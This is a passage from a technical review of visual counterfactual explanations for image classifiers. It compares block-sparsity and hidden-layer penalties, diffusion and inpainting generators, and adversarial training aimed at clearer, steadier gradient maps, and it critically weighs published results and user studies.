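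Networks trained against few-pixel attacks might produce more readable sparse perturbations, since a few stray dots are less likely to change their classification. Research on these networks is about security and measures accuracy under attack, so it is unclear whether their sparse perturbations form recognisable features. Researchers could test this directly by running the same l1 and l1.5 searches on one of these networks and on an l2-trained network of the same design, with budgets that give equal confidence in the target class. They would then ask people who do not know the target class what has appeared in the images.

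## Can the change be made to follow object parts instead of scattered pixels?

An l1 or l1.5 budget limits how much of a picture changes, but not where. Moving the changed pixels around leaves every lp norm the same, so a budget large enough for a new ear also allows the same number of dots scattered over the sky. Here are two perturbations of a grey image of 4 by 4 pixels:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.4&0&0\\0.4&0.4&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0&0&0.4\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0.4&0&0&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

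Changes A and B both have an l1 size of 1.6, an l2 size of 0.8 and an l-infinity size of 0.4, but A looks like a small square and B looks like four specks.

The same problem arises in real photographs. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) computed integrated gradients for a photograph that a ResNet-50 labelled "squirrel". The 5% of pixels with the highest values were widely scattered. They then divided the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, summed the absolute values in each, and kept the squares with the highest sums until these covered 5% of the picture. These squares fell on the squirrel's head. Integrated gradients can therefore locate an object part even when the pixels with the highest values are scattered.

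### Switching off whole blocks

A *group sparsity* penalty builds this kind of grouping into the search. It divides the image into blocks, takes the l2 norm of the perturbation $\delta_G$ in each block $G$, and adds up the results:

$$\sum_G \|\delta_G\|_2$$

With blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, A's penalty is 0.8 because all its changes lie in one block. B changes one pixel in each of four blocks, so its penalty is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6.

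Under an l2 budget the first small change to any value is almost free, but here the first change to an untouched block has a real cost, so the block stays at zero unless its gradients are large enough together. Once a block has changed, small changes to its other values are almost free again. The optimiser applies this rule by shrinking the values $c_G$ that it would otherwise give the block:

$$\delta_G=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{t}{\|c_G\|_2}\right)c_G$$

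The threshold $t$ rises with the weight of the penalty. Suppose $t$ is 0.5. A block with values (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) has an l2 norm of 1, so every value is halved. A block with values (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) has a norm of 0.4, so all four are set to zero. The 0.1 in the first block stays nonzero because the larger values around it raise the block's norm above the threshold. An l1 penalty with the same threshold would shrink each value separately and keep only the 0.9, reduced to 0.4.

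In *Structured Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) added this penalty to a search that also penalised the squared l2 size of the perturbation. They used blocks of 2 by 2 pixels on small images and 13 by 13 on ImageNet. The table compares their ImageNet results, for randomly chosen target classes, with those of Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, which has no block penalty. Both attacks always succeeded.

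| Average on ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner | With block penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 263,140 | 52,328 |
| l1 size | 198 | 152 |
| l2 size | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| Largest change | 0.030 | 0.075 |

The penalty reduced the share of changed values from about 98% to 20%, or roughly 100 of the 529 blocks. On ImageNet, the l2 size rose by more than half and the largest change was 2.5 times as large, although Xu and colleagues describe the distortion as comparable to that of other attacks. When they trimmed the Carlini and Wagner perturbations to the same number of changed values, only 6.7% still worked, so the faint changes across the rest of the image had evidently contributed a lot to the attack's success.

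To measure interpretability, Xu and colleagues compared the perturbations with class activation maps, which mark the regions that most support a class. They divided the l2 norm of the perturbation inside the marked region by the l2 norm of the whole perturbation. Over 500 ImageNet examples, this ratio averaged 0.77 with the block penalty and 0.65 with the Carlini and Wagner attack. The block penalty had a smaller advantage in a second comparison, which used a map of the most sensitive pixels.

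These scores measure whether the changes are in a place that matters to the classifier. A block of meaningless noise on a goose's head would score as well as a change that made the head look like a horse's. The researchers point to examples in which the changed blocks follow the shape of the target object, such as the frame of a unicycle, but they did not test the changes on human viewers. Their ImageNet classifier also had standard training.

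The blocks also follow a fixed grid, so they may not match the shapes of parts like ears and tails. Xu and colleagues tried overlapping blocks, which avoid hard boundaries but change more pixels. On handwritten digits, the average rose from 119 to 157 pixels.

### Penalising changes inside the network

Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, used no blocks. Their search limits how far a perturbation shifts the classifier's hidden layers, the intermediate steps between the pixels and the class scores. It minimises

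$$(M(x+\delta)-T)^2+\lambda'\sum_l\|h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2$$

$M$ is the current class's lead over its nearest rival, and $T$ is a negative target, so the search pushes the current class behind a rival. The outputs of hidden layer $l$ are $h_l$, and $\lambda'$ and $\lambda$ weight the two distances. The middle term is a perceptual loss, and the "ball" is the set of pictures whose hidden-layer outputs stay within some distance of the original's.

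The reasoning is that deep networks can amplify a tiny change from layer to layer, and an ordinary adversarial perturbation uses the directions in which this amplification is strongest. The extra term penalizes changes in those directions. Suppose that two pixels affect $M$ equally, but the shift in the hidden layers per unit of change, $s$, is 1 for the first pixel and 3 for the second. If the two pixels affect separate hidden features and both weights are 1, the best change to each pixel is proportional to $1/(1+s^2)$, which gives 1/2 for the first and 1/10 for the second. Without the extra term, both would change equally.

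This explains why the perturbation becomes more concentrated, but not why it should concentrate on the object. For that to happen, background pixels must affect the answer mainly through amplification, while object pixels affect it more directly. The evidence for this comes from experiments by Elliott and colleagues, in which penalising more and higher layers generally made the perturbation more compact and placed it better on the object.

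They turned each perturbation into a saliency map by squaring the changes and blurring the result. They then drew a box around the largest highlighted region and counted a success if its overlap with the true box was at least half of their combined area. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs the error rates were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 |
| Perturbation without the hidden-layer term | 0.46 |
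| Integrated gradients | 0.44 |
| Perturbation with the hidden-layer term | 0.43 |
| The same, multiplied by the input gradient | 0.41 |

The hidden-layer term reduced the error by a modest three percentage points, or about 60 photographs, and the researchers chose which layers to penalise using 1,000 photographs that apparently belong to the same 2,000. More surprisingly, an ordinary adversarial perturbation of a standard classifier, made without the term and then blurred, located objects slightly better than Grad-CAM did. As with the squirrel, the perturbation already contained much of the information about location, and combining neighbouring pixels revealed it.

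Some apparent errors in the maps may correctly show what the classifier uses. The maps also highlighted children next to a tricycle and people in front of a mountain. If the classifier uses children as evidence for "tricycle", the map is right and the box is the wrong standard for judging it. Randomising the network's layers, starting from the output, made the maps spread out and eventually almost vanish, so the maps do depend on what the network has learned.

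Elliott and colleagues designed the method for standard classifiers, as an alternative to training a robust one, and ran these tests on one such network, VGG. The changes were still invisible to the eye, so the method can show where a classifier is sensitive, but not how a cougar would have to change to look like a cheetah.

### Drawing the change with a generator

Image generators can produce whole ears and coats because they have learned what photographs look like. The most common choice is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, use one as follows:

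1. Add noise to the photograph up to the halfway point of the diffusion process, which erases fine detail but keeps the layout.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean picture, and compute the classifier's gradient for the target class on that estimate, since most classifiers have never seen noisy pictures.
3. Take one denoising step, shifted towards higher confidence in the target class and towards a smaller l1 distance from the original.
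4. Repeat the second and third operations until no noise is left.

Each denoising step tends to remove patterns that do not occur in photographs, including most adversarial noise. When a standard classifier guided the process, almost no visible change remained. With one such classifier, Swin, the confidence that a ladybird picture showed a weevil reached 0.99, although the picture looked almost the same.

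For a standard classifier, Augustin and colleagues also compute the gradient of a robust one. If the two gradients are more than 30° apart, they turn the robust gradient towards the standard one until the angle is 30°. They call this *cone projection*. Because the angle is below 90°, a small enough step in this direction still raises the standard classifier's confidence. The resulting pictures showed recognisable features of the target class.

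A study with 20 people used all three methods below to explain the same robust classifier, so cone projection was not needed. Participants said whether each picture was realistic and whether its changes were meaningful and subtle.

| Method | Meaningful | Realistic | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion counterfactuals | 62.0% | 34.7% | 45.0% |
| l1.5 counterfactuals | 48.4% | 24.6% | 50.6% |
| Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method | 38.7% | 52.2% | 31.0% |

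Blended Diffusion's images were rated the most realistic but the least meaningful. An image could count as realistic without showing the target class, and this method's images often bore little resemblance to the original. Diffusion counterfactuals changed the image more than the l1.5 method, with an average l1 distance of 12,799 against 5,139, so some of their advantage may come from larger changes.

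Experts could hardly tell the best diffusion images from real ones. In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023) showed six ophthalmologists and four AI specialists sets of three retinal photographs, one of them generated. Participants identified the diffusion images 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. When the generated image came from an earlier pixel-based method, ophthalmologists identified it 90.4% of the time and AI specialists 80.6%. Two of the AI specialists co-wrote the paper.

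The paper calls the pixel-based images "sparse counterfactuals", but they were made with an l4 budget, which spreads changes more evenly than l2 does. The study is therefore not evidence that sparse changes look artificial. A later version, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025), adds that experts could classify the generated images as accurately as real ones. This is good evidence that the disease signs were recognisable, but it does not test whether the experts learned anything about the classifier.

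### How much of the picture comes from the classifier?

A generator learns to produce features such as ears and lesions whether or not the classifier uses them. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) repeats a common criticism that generative methods can produce plausible images that do not match the classifier's decision logic. In the retinal study, for example, the diffusion model guided by a standard classifier removed lesions from diseased eyes but added hardly noticeable ones to healthy eyes. A diffusion model may replace a lesion with ordinary retina without the classifier's guidance, so the disappearance of a lesion is weak evidence that the classifier relied on it.

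Cone projection adds a second outside influence. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two classifiers' gradients for 100 images at 100 steps each, and it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases. The projection therefore almost always applies. The resulting direction is

$$0.87\,v+0.5\,w$$

where $v$ is the direction of the standard classifier's gradient and $w$ is the part of the robust one at right angles to it, both scaled to length 1. By squared length, the robust classifier contributes only a quarter of the step. But the standard gradient alone changed almost nothing visible in the ladybird, so that quarter may account for most of what a viewer sees. The visible weevil could then come mainly from the robust classifier, while an invisible pattern changes the standard classifier's answer.

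*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a network whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing to explain. Other classifiers still assigned 14% to 23% of the resulting pictures to the target class. Without cone projection, the share fell to 0% to 4%, so the features had come from the robust classifier. The pictures guided by the random network were also 89% to 98% as far from the originals, in l1 distance, as those guided by five networks trained without adversarial training. A difference map from this method may therefore show mostly changes that would have appeared even with a random network.

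Väth and colleagues suggest rejecting any picture that the explained classifier does not assign to the target class. This would remove all the random network's pictures, but it would not solve the problem for trained networks. With cone projection, ConvNeXt, a standard classifier, assigned 95% of its pictures to the target class, and the older network AlexNet assigned 36% of them to that class. Without cone projection, these shares fell to 83% and 6%. Most of the pictures made without cone projection therefore changed ConvNeXt's classification without showing features that AlexNet could recognise.

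Augustin and colleagues trained their diffusion model without class labels, so information about the target class has to come from one of the classifiers. Their images also differed between classifiers. Generated counterfactuals can reveal changes that nobody requested. In an example from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), a classifier changed its prediction from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair became darker, but also when the person gained a beard.

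This shows that the classifier can influence the picture, but not how much of a given picture it accounts for. Researchers could run the same process with the classifier switched off and show both results, so that viewers could discount what the generator does alone. They could also add a little noise to the finished picture and remove it again without guidance. If the classifier still labels the picture "weevil", the visible features are probably enough to produce that label.

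### Limiting the change to a region

Realistic changes can still be hard to interpret if there are too many of them. In an example from Sobieski and colleagues, an earlier method turned a jay into a bulbul, another bird, by changing the head, the feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption. Any of these changes could have altered the classifier's answer. Their own method allows changes only inside a chosen region.

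In Sobieski and colleagues' method, a generator trained to fill in missing parts of photographs redraws the region, guided by the classifier's gradient. The surroundings stay intact during the redrawing, so the intermediate pictures look more like the photographs a standard classifier was trained on. The method also smooths and rescales the gradients, and it doesn't need a robust classifier. The region can come from the grid method used on the squirrel, a program that outlines a named object, or a user who paints it by hand.

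With automatically chosen regions covering 10% of the image, the method turned cheetahs into cougars and cougars into cheetahs with a flip rate of 100% and an FID of 17.2. The diffusion method of Augustin and colleagues had a flip rate of 99% and an FID of 46.9. The lower FID comes partly from leaving 90% of each photograph untouched, which keeps it realistic.

The researchers argue that limiting the change to a region supports causal conclusions. If the answer changes, something inside the region caused it, since nothing else differed. This doesn't show that the classifier normally relies on that region, because changing many other regions may also be enough. When the researchers used arbitrary masks covering 10% to 20% of the picture, the answer still changed in 88% to 97% of cases. In one photograph, giving a cat tiger markings on either its paws or its snout was enough to make the classifier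 answer "tiger".

The choice of region also determines what an explanation can show. If only the lemons in a fruit bowl may change, the explanation cannot show that the classifier also responds to the bowl, so someone looking for spurious features would have to try several regions and compare the results.

Later methods divide the work between classifier and generator differently. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a saliency method to choose the region to change and does not need a robust classifier. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds the classifier into the generator, so that users can switch named concepts on and off. Switching named concepts makes the changes easier to describe, but the method explains its built-in classifier rather than one the user already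 has.

He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, use no classifier. Their method learns which features distinguish two sets of medical images, such as those of patients and healthy people, and swaps only those features. They present independence from a classifier's biases as an advantage. It may be one for learning about a disease, but anyone checking a classifier needs to see its biases.

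| Method | What it constrains | Extra model | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block penalty (Xu and colleagues) | How many blocks change | None | Thin parts that fill little of a block |
| Hidden-layer penalty (Elliott and colleagues) | Shifts in the classifier's hidden layers | None | What the target class would look like |
| Diffusion (Augustin and colleagues) | Realism and l1 distance | Diffusion model, plus a robust classifier when explaining a standard one | Unnatural patterns that the classifier uses |
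| Region limit (Sobieski and colleagues) | Where changes may appear, and realism | Inpainting generator | Reliance on anything outside the region |
| Classifier-free (He and Gori) | Features that differ between two sets of images | Generator | The classifier's own behaviour |

Block penalties and region limits can both be used without a generator. On a robust classifier, a pixel-based search could set $\delta$ to zero outside a chosen region after every step, or shrink each block using the formula above. The pictures would probably look less realistic than a diffusion model's, but every visible change would come from the classifier under study.

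## Can a classifier be trained so that its explanations are easier to read?

Another option is to keep the search unchanged and train the classifier to have sparse, grouped or steady input gradients. Most research on this examines plain gradient maps rather than running a full search. Its results apply best to l2 explanations, because the first step of an l2 search copies the gradient, and least to l-infinity explanations, which stay dense anyway.

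### Choosing a penalty for the gradient

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, generalise the dual-norm argument, by which l-infinity training penalises the l1 norm of the gradient. They replace the fixed budget with a price $h(\delta)$ that the attacker pays for a perturbation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\delta\; L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-h(\delta)\Big]$$

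In the linear approximation, the inner maximum is the ordinary loss plus

$$h^*(g)=\max_\delta\,\big(\delta\cdot g-h(\delta)\big)$$

where $g$ is the input gradient of the loss. Mathematicians call $h^*$ the Fenchel conjugate of $h$. A designer can therefore choose the penalty that the gradient should have and work backwards to the price. A fixed budget is the special case in which perturbations cost nothing inside the budget and infinitely much outside it.

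| Penalty on the gradient | Intended result | Training perturbation, in one step |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$ | Few pixels | $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$ |
| $\varepsilon\sum_G\lVert g_G\rVert_2$ | Few blocks | $\varepsilon\,g_G/\lVert g_G\rVert_2$ in each block $G$ |
| $\varepsilon_1\lVert g\rVert_1+\varepsilon_2\lVert g\rVert_2^2$ (elastic net) | Few pixels, chosen more consistently | $\varepsilon_1\,\text{sign}(g)+2\varepsilon_2\,g$ |

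Suppose two blocks have the gradients (8, 4) and (2, 1). The block version perturbs both by $\varepsilon$ times (0.89, 0.45), so the weak block receives as large a perturbation as the strong one. Lowering either block's norm by 1 reduces the penalty equally, but losing the weak block usually harms the classifier less. Training therefore tends to push entire weak blocks towards zero.

Gong and colleagues prefer training the classifier this way to cleaning up a finished map. To measure the effect of cleaning, they removed pixels in the order of importance given by a map and recorded how far the classifier's output fell. Deleting weak values from the gradient map reduced this score by 3% after 20 removal steps, 19% after 50 and 36% after 100. Their own maps lose nothing on this measure, but only because they are plain gradients, which are the baseline for the comparison. Their method also produces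 a different classifier, so it can't explain why an existing network made a mistake.

### How much sparser the gradients become

These studies again usually use the Gini index, which compares how much of a map's total comes from its weaker values with how much would come from them if all values were equal. The gradient (8, 4, 2, 1) scores 0.38, and the l1.5 step computed from it scores 0.59. Independent random values from a bell curve would score about 0.41, so a score near 0.4 or 0.5 doesn't show that a map is focused.

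Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNet classifiers on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They also computed DiffROAR, which tests whether a map ranks pixels correctly. It trains new networks on pictures with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels removed, then compares their accuracy. A higher score is better.

| Training | Gini index | Accuracy | DiffROAR |
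|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.47 | 89.0% | 1.81 |
| l1 penalty, 0.01 | 0.57 | 90.5% | 2.95 |
| l1 penalty, 0.05 | 0.62 | 84.1% | 2.12 |
| l1 penalty, 0.10 | 0.66 | 78.9% | 1.97 |
| Block penalty, 0.10 | 0.50 | 86.8% | 2.57 |
| Block penalty, 0.50 | 0.49 | 87.6% | 1.32 |
| Block penalty, 1.00 | 0.53 | 83.8% | 0.40 |
| Elastic net, 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.57 | 87.7% | 3.24 |

The mildest l1 penalty made the gradients sparser without reducing accuracy. The paper describes the losses in accuracy as zero or minor, but the strongest l1 penalty reduced it by ten points. Greater sparsity did not make the maps better at ranking pixels, as measured by DiffROAR. The DiffROAR score fell as the l1 penalty grew, and the two stronger block penalties scored below standard training.

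The Gini index is a poor test of the block penalty because, like the lp norms, it ignores where values are in the map. Gong and colleagues looked at examples to judge whether their maps were better connected.

Gong and colleagues also added the gradient penalties directly to ordinary training, without perturbed pictures. The maps stayed unstructured, although this should have worked too if the linear approximation fully explained the effect of adversarial training. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising such a loss. Training on random noise gave somewhat cleaner maps than standard training but much noisier ones than adversarial training.

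Adversarial training can make an explanation depend less on the particular training run. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights, with a tenth of the training images exchanged. The two networks' gradient maps for the same photograph agreed more closely after adversarial training, and most closely with the elastic net.

### Training gradients towards where experts look

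The same mathematics allows a different penalty for each pixel. Gong and colleagues used bird photographs with records of where experts looked while identifying the species. During training, they applied harmful perturbations to the pixels that experts ignored and helpful ones to the pixels that experts studied. This discourages the classifier from relying on the ignored pixels and encourages it to rely on the studied ones.

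The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the gradient map and the top 5% in the gaze map rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. Ordinary l2 training barely changed the overlap, so robustness alone did not direct the gradient to where experts look.

This makes the map easier to accept, which can both help and hinder someone looking for faults. The gradient is still the classifier's own, so less weight on the background means the classifier is less sensitive to it. But a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the image. A classifier could be insensitive to slightly brighter grass and still change its answer if the grass disappeared.

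### Smoothing the features inside the network

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, studied whether a gradient map stays the same when the picture changes slightly. They begin with a one-layer model, $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, whose gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. Between two pictures $x$ and $x'$, this gradient changes by at most

$$\sup|H''|\;\|w\|_2^2\;\|x'-x\|_2$$

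The map is therefore steady if the function $H$ bends little and the weights are small. The bound holds only for a smooth function, so it does not cover a deep network with ReLUs. But it suggests that reducing abrupt fluctuations inside the network, before they reach the gradient, could make the map steadier.

Bhusal and colleagues do this with a small block near the start of the network. An early layer produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, each of which records where some simple pattern occurs. The block blurs every grid with a filter of 3 by 3 cells, mixes the blurred grids using learned weights and adds the result to the originals:

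$$A_{\text{new}} = A + W\,G(A)$$

Here $A$ is the stack, $G$ the blur and $W$ the mixing. An even blur leaves a broad patch of 1s unchanged but turns fine stripes that alternate between 1 and −1 into −1/3 and 1/3. If $W$ adds the blurred copy to the original, the patch doubles to 2 and the stripes shrink to 2/3 and −2/3. But $W$ is learned, and if it subtracted the copy instead, the patch would vanish and the stripes would grow stronger. The block therefore makes smoothing easy for the network to learn but does not force it.

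Bhusal and colleagues measured how stable a map is using *relative output stability*. They altered a picture slightly in many ways that left the predicted class unchanged, divided the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores, and took the largest ratio. Despite its name, a higher value means a less stable map, so it is listed in the table as instability. All values are for plain gradients, averaged over 1,000 test pictures.

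| Pictures and measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette, instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the gradients much sparser on the two datasets of small images. On ImageNette, the only dataset with normal-sized photographs, it increased sparsity by just 0.02, and smoothing added another 0.01. The ImageNette network was hardly robust, however. It was trained with a perturbation budget of only 1/255 and classified 12.2% of attacked images correctly, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Gong and colleagues found a gain of 0.10 on the same ten classes with a different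 network, so the result depends heavily on the details of training.

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes maps sparser but less stable relative to the output. Much of this instability could come from how they measure it. They divide the relative change in the map by the change in the classifier's scores, and adversarial training shrinks the divisor because it is designed to keep the scores from changing. If a standard classifier's map changes by 10% while its scores change by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. If a robust classifier's map changes by 5% and its scores by 0.1, the ratio is 0.5, so the robust classifier is rated less stable even though its map changed less. Adversarial training also pushes many gradient values close to zero, where a tiny shift is a large relative change.

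Comparing the maps directly before and after adding noise to the picture gave a different result. The maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of standard networks, and the smoothing block reduced the change further, most clearly on ImageNette. This comparison is better evidence for the smoothing block than the instability scores are. In addition, 65 graduate students rated the smoothed maps highest.

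The improvements in the instability scores may be no larger than the differences between training runs. By Bhusal and colleagues' formula, the Gaussian blur has a width of about 5 cells for CIFAR-10 and 34 for ImageNette, but the filter covers only 3 by 3 cells. A Gaussian that wide is almost flat across the filter, so the filter is nearly the same as the plain averaging filter that the researchers tested separately. Yet on ImageNette the instability was 2.77 with the Gaussian filter and 2.52 with the averaging filter. That gap is more than twice the improvement from 2.88 to 2.77 that the researchers attribute to Gaussian smoothing. They report no repeated training runs, which would show how much the scores vary from run to run.

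### Which training norm gives the best counterfactuals?

In an appendix, Boreiko and colleagues test how training affects full counterfactual searches by comparing seven CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, adversarially trained with different norms and budgets. The FID scores (lower is better) are again averages over ordinary and unusual starting pictures.

| Training norm and budget | Accuracy | Accuracy under l1.5 attack | FID, l1.5 pictures | FID, l2 pictures |
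|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, 0.1 | 91.6% | 54.8% | 31.6 | 34.3 |
| l2, 0.25 | 90.8% | 62.2% | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| l2, 0.5 | 88.8% | 66.2% | 31.2 | 31.7 |
| l2, 0.75 | 84.8% | 67.1% | 32.2 | 32.3 |
| l2, 1.0 | 80.6% | 64.9% | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 82.8% | 44.6% | 44.0 | 40.5 |
| l1, 12 | 87.1% | 66.8% | 31.2 | 34.4 |

Boreiko and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and found an l2 budget of 0.1 too small. Budgets from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar results, and 1.0 brought more artefacts. Of the seven networks, they thought the l1-trained one gave the best pictures. Its FID score ties with that of an l2 network on l1.5 pictures and is worse than most on l2 pictures, so the case for l1 training rests on a few examples. The l-infinity network is clearly the worst on both measures.

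In these small networks, unlike the ImageNet ones, better resistance to l1.5 attacks did not lead to more realistic l1.5 pictures. The network trained with an l2 budget of 0.25 had the best FID, although three other l2 networks were more resistant. Once a classifier is robust enough to rule out invisible changes, making it more robust apparently does little for the pictures and lowers accuracy.

Fine-tuning for several norms had a larger effect. Boreiko and colleagues fine-tuned a much bigger l2-trained CIFAR-10 network with attacks in several norms. The FID improved from 32.4 to 26.3 for l1.5 pictures and from 34.9 to 26.7 for l2 pictures, while the network's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 90.8%. This fine-tuning also helped on ImageNet, so it is the best-supported choice for someone who wants to try several norms on one classifier.

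### Teaching the classifier when to be unsure

A robust classifier can still be very confident about a picture that shows none of its classes. This matters for explanations because a search for high confidence may stop adding features too early. Augustin and colleagues address it with a method called RATIO, which adds a second kind of adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_o}L(\theta,u+\delta,\text{uniform})\Big]$$

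The first term is ordinary adversarial training. In the second, $u$ is an unrelated picture and "uniform" means equal probability for every class, which is 10% each on CIFAR-10. The attacker tries to make the classifier confident about $u$, and training pushes the prediction back toward uniform. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

On CIFAR-10, a RATIO network with $\varepsilon_i=0.25$ and $\varepsilon_o=1$ reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 0.5. Under l2 attacks of size 0.5, both were about 70% accurate. On unrelated pictures, the average confidence in the top class was 34% for RATIO, compared with 56% for adversarial training.

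The counterfactuals improved less than one might expect from these numbers. On CIFAR-10 test pictures, Augustin and colleagues found that both networks added pointed ears, wheels and antlers about equally well. RATIO produced fewer artefacts on photographs of house numbers. Its advantage was clearest when the search started from unrelated pictures, where the ordinary robust network often became confident before strong features of the class appeared.

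Later FID scores from Boreiko and colleagues fit this account. For l1.5 pictures made from unusual starting pictures, RATIO scored 30.4 and the network fine-tuned for several norms scored 43.4. With ordinary starting pictures, RATIO scored 11.7 and the other network 9.2. The unusual starting picture they show comes from the collection that supplied RATIO's unrelated training pictures. If the unusual starting pictures used for the scores did too, RATIO had an advantage that might not extend to other collections.

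A newer approach includes the explanations in the training loss. The method in *Counterfactual Training* (2026) generates counterfactuals during training and contrasts them with real examples of the target class, lowering a quantity called energy for the real examples and raising it for the counterfactuals. The two effects increasingly cancel as the counterfactuals become more plausible. The method is related to JEM, an earlier energy-based classifier. JEM generated its contrasting examples by random sampling, whereas the new method searches for counterfactuals directly. Augustin and colleagues found that JEM's counterfactuals contained class features but also many artefacts.

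### The price in accuracy

All these methods change the classifier's accuracy. The table compares standard and modified networks within each study. "Restricted ImageNet" groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

| Study | Pictures | Standard | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial | ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% |
| Bhusal and colleagues, with smoothing | ImageNette | 96.3% | 66.6% |
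| Bhusal and colleagues, with smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.8% |
| Augustin and colleagues, RATIO | CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 93.5% |
| Augustin and colleagues, RATIO | Restricted ImageNet | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| Boreiko and colleagues, several norms | ImageNet | 76.0% | 57.5% |

The ImageNette network with smoothing misclassifies one picture in three, compared with one in 27 for the standard network. That is a very large loss of accuracy for a rise in the Gini index from 0.51 to 0.54. The other rows show that the loss can be much smaller, particularly when the classes are few and easy to tell apart.

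Robust classifiers have also become more accurate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers from a public leaderboard with standard ones. Robust ImageNet classifiers published in 2019 had an average accuracy of 62.6%, while those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%. Over the same period, the best standard classifier improved from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap shrank from 25 percentage points to 14.

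Part of the remaining gap comes from comparing networks of different designs. The robust ImageNet classifiers were on average 8.5 points less accurate than standard networks of the same design. This probably understates the loss of accuracy somewhat, because Bunzel used an older, weaker training recipe for many of the standard networks. On CIFAR-10, the average gap was 7.6 points for l-infinity training and 3.5 for l2 training, although many of these comparisons are between networks of similar but not identical design.

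The most robust ImageNet classifier in the comparison correctly classifies 78.8% of unmodified photographs and 62.1% of attacked ones. The leaderboard has no entries newer than 2024, and researchers still use models of that generation. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes a ConvNeXt-L network whose accuracy is also 78.8%.

These accurate ImageNet classifiers were trained to resist l-infinity attacks. In a study by Boreiko and colleagues, classifiers trained this way produced the least realistic counterfactuals of the robust classifiers. Fine-tuning for several norms might fix this, as it did for the older l-infinity network in that study, though that network's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 57.6%. A similar loss would leave a modern network at about 74%, nearly as accurate as the study's standard ResNet-50. It is unknown whether the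 modern network's counterfactuals would improve as much, because the study compared only ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet.

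## Which pictures do people rate as clear?

Most judgements of these pictures' clarity have come from automatic scores or from the researchers who made the pictures. Boreiko and colleagues also asked 18 volunteers, all machine-learning researchers who did not work on visual counterfactuals and had not seen the pictures before. For each of 94 target images, the volunteers saw three altered versions together, made with l1, l1.5 and l2 budgets for the same robust ImageNet network. They picked which versions, if any, fitted each of three descriptions.

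| Share of votes | l1 | l1.5 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Adds meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle yet understandable changes | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The l1.5 pictures looked subtler and more realistic than the l2 pictures, but no more meaningful. The extra changes scattered over the background of the l2 pictures apparently made them look worse without hiding the features of the target class.

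The l1 pictures, which have the sparsest changes, did worst on all three questions. The question about subtlety asked for changes that were also understandable, and a few bright dots are hard to understand. The l1 search may also have made less progress towards the target class, as it did with the Samoyed. A comparison at equal confidence would show how much of the low rating is due to sparsity.

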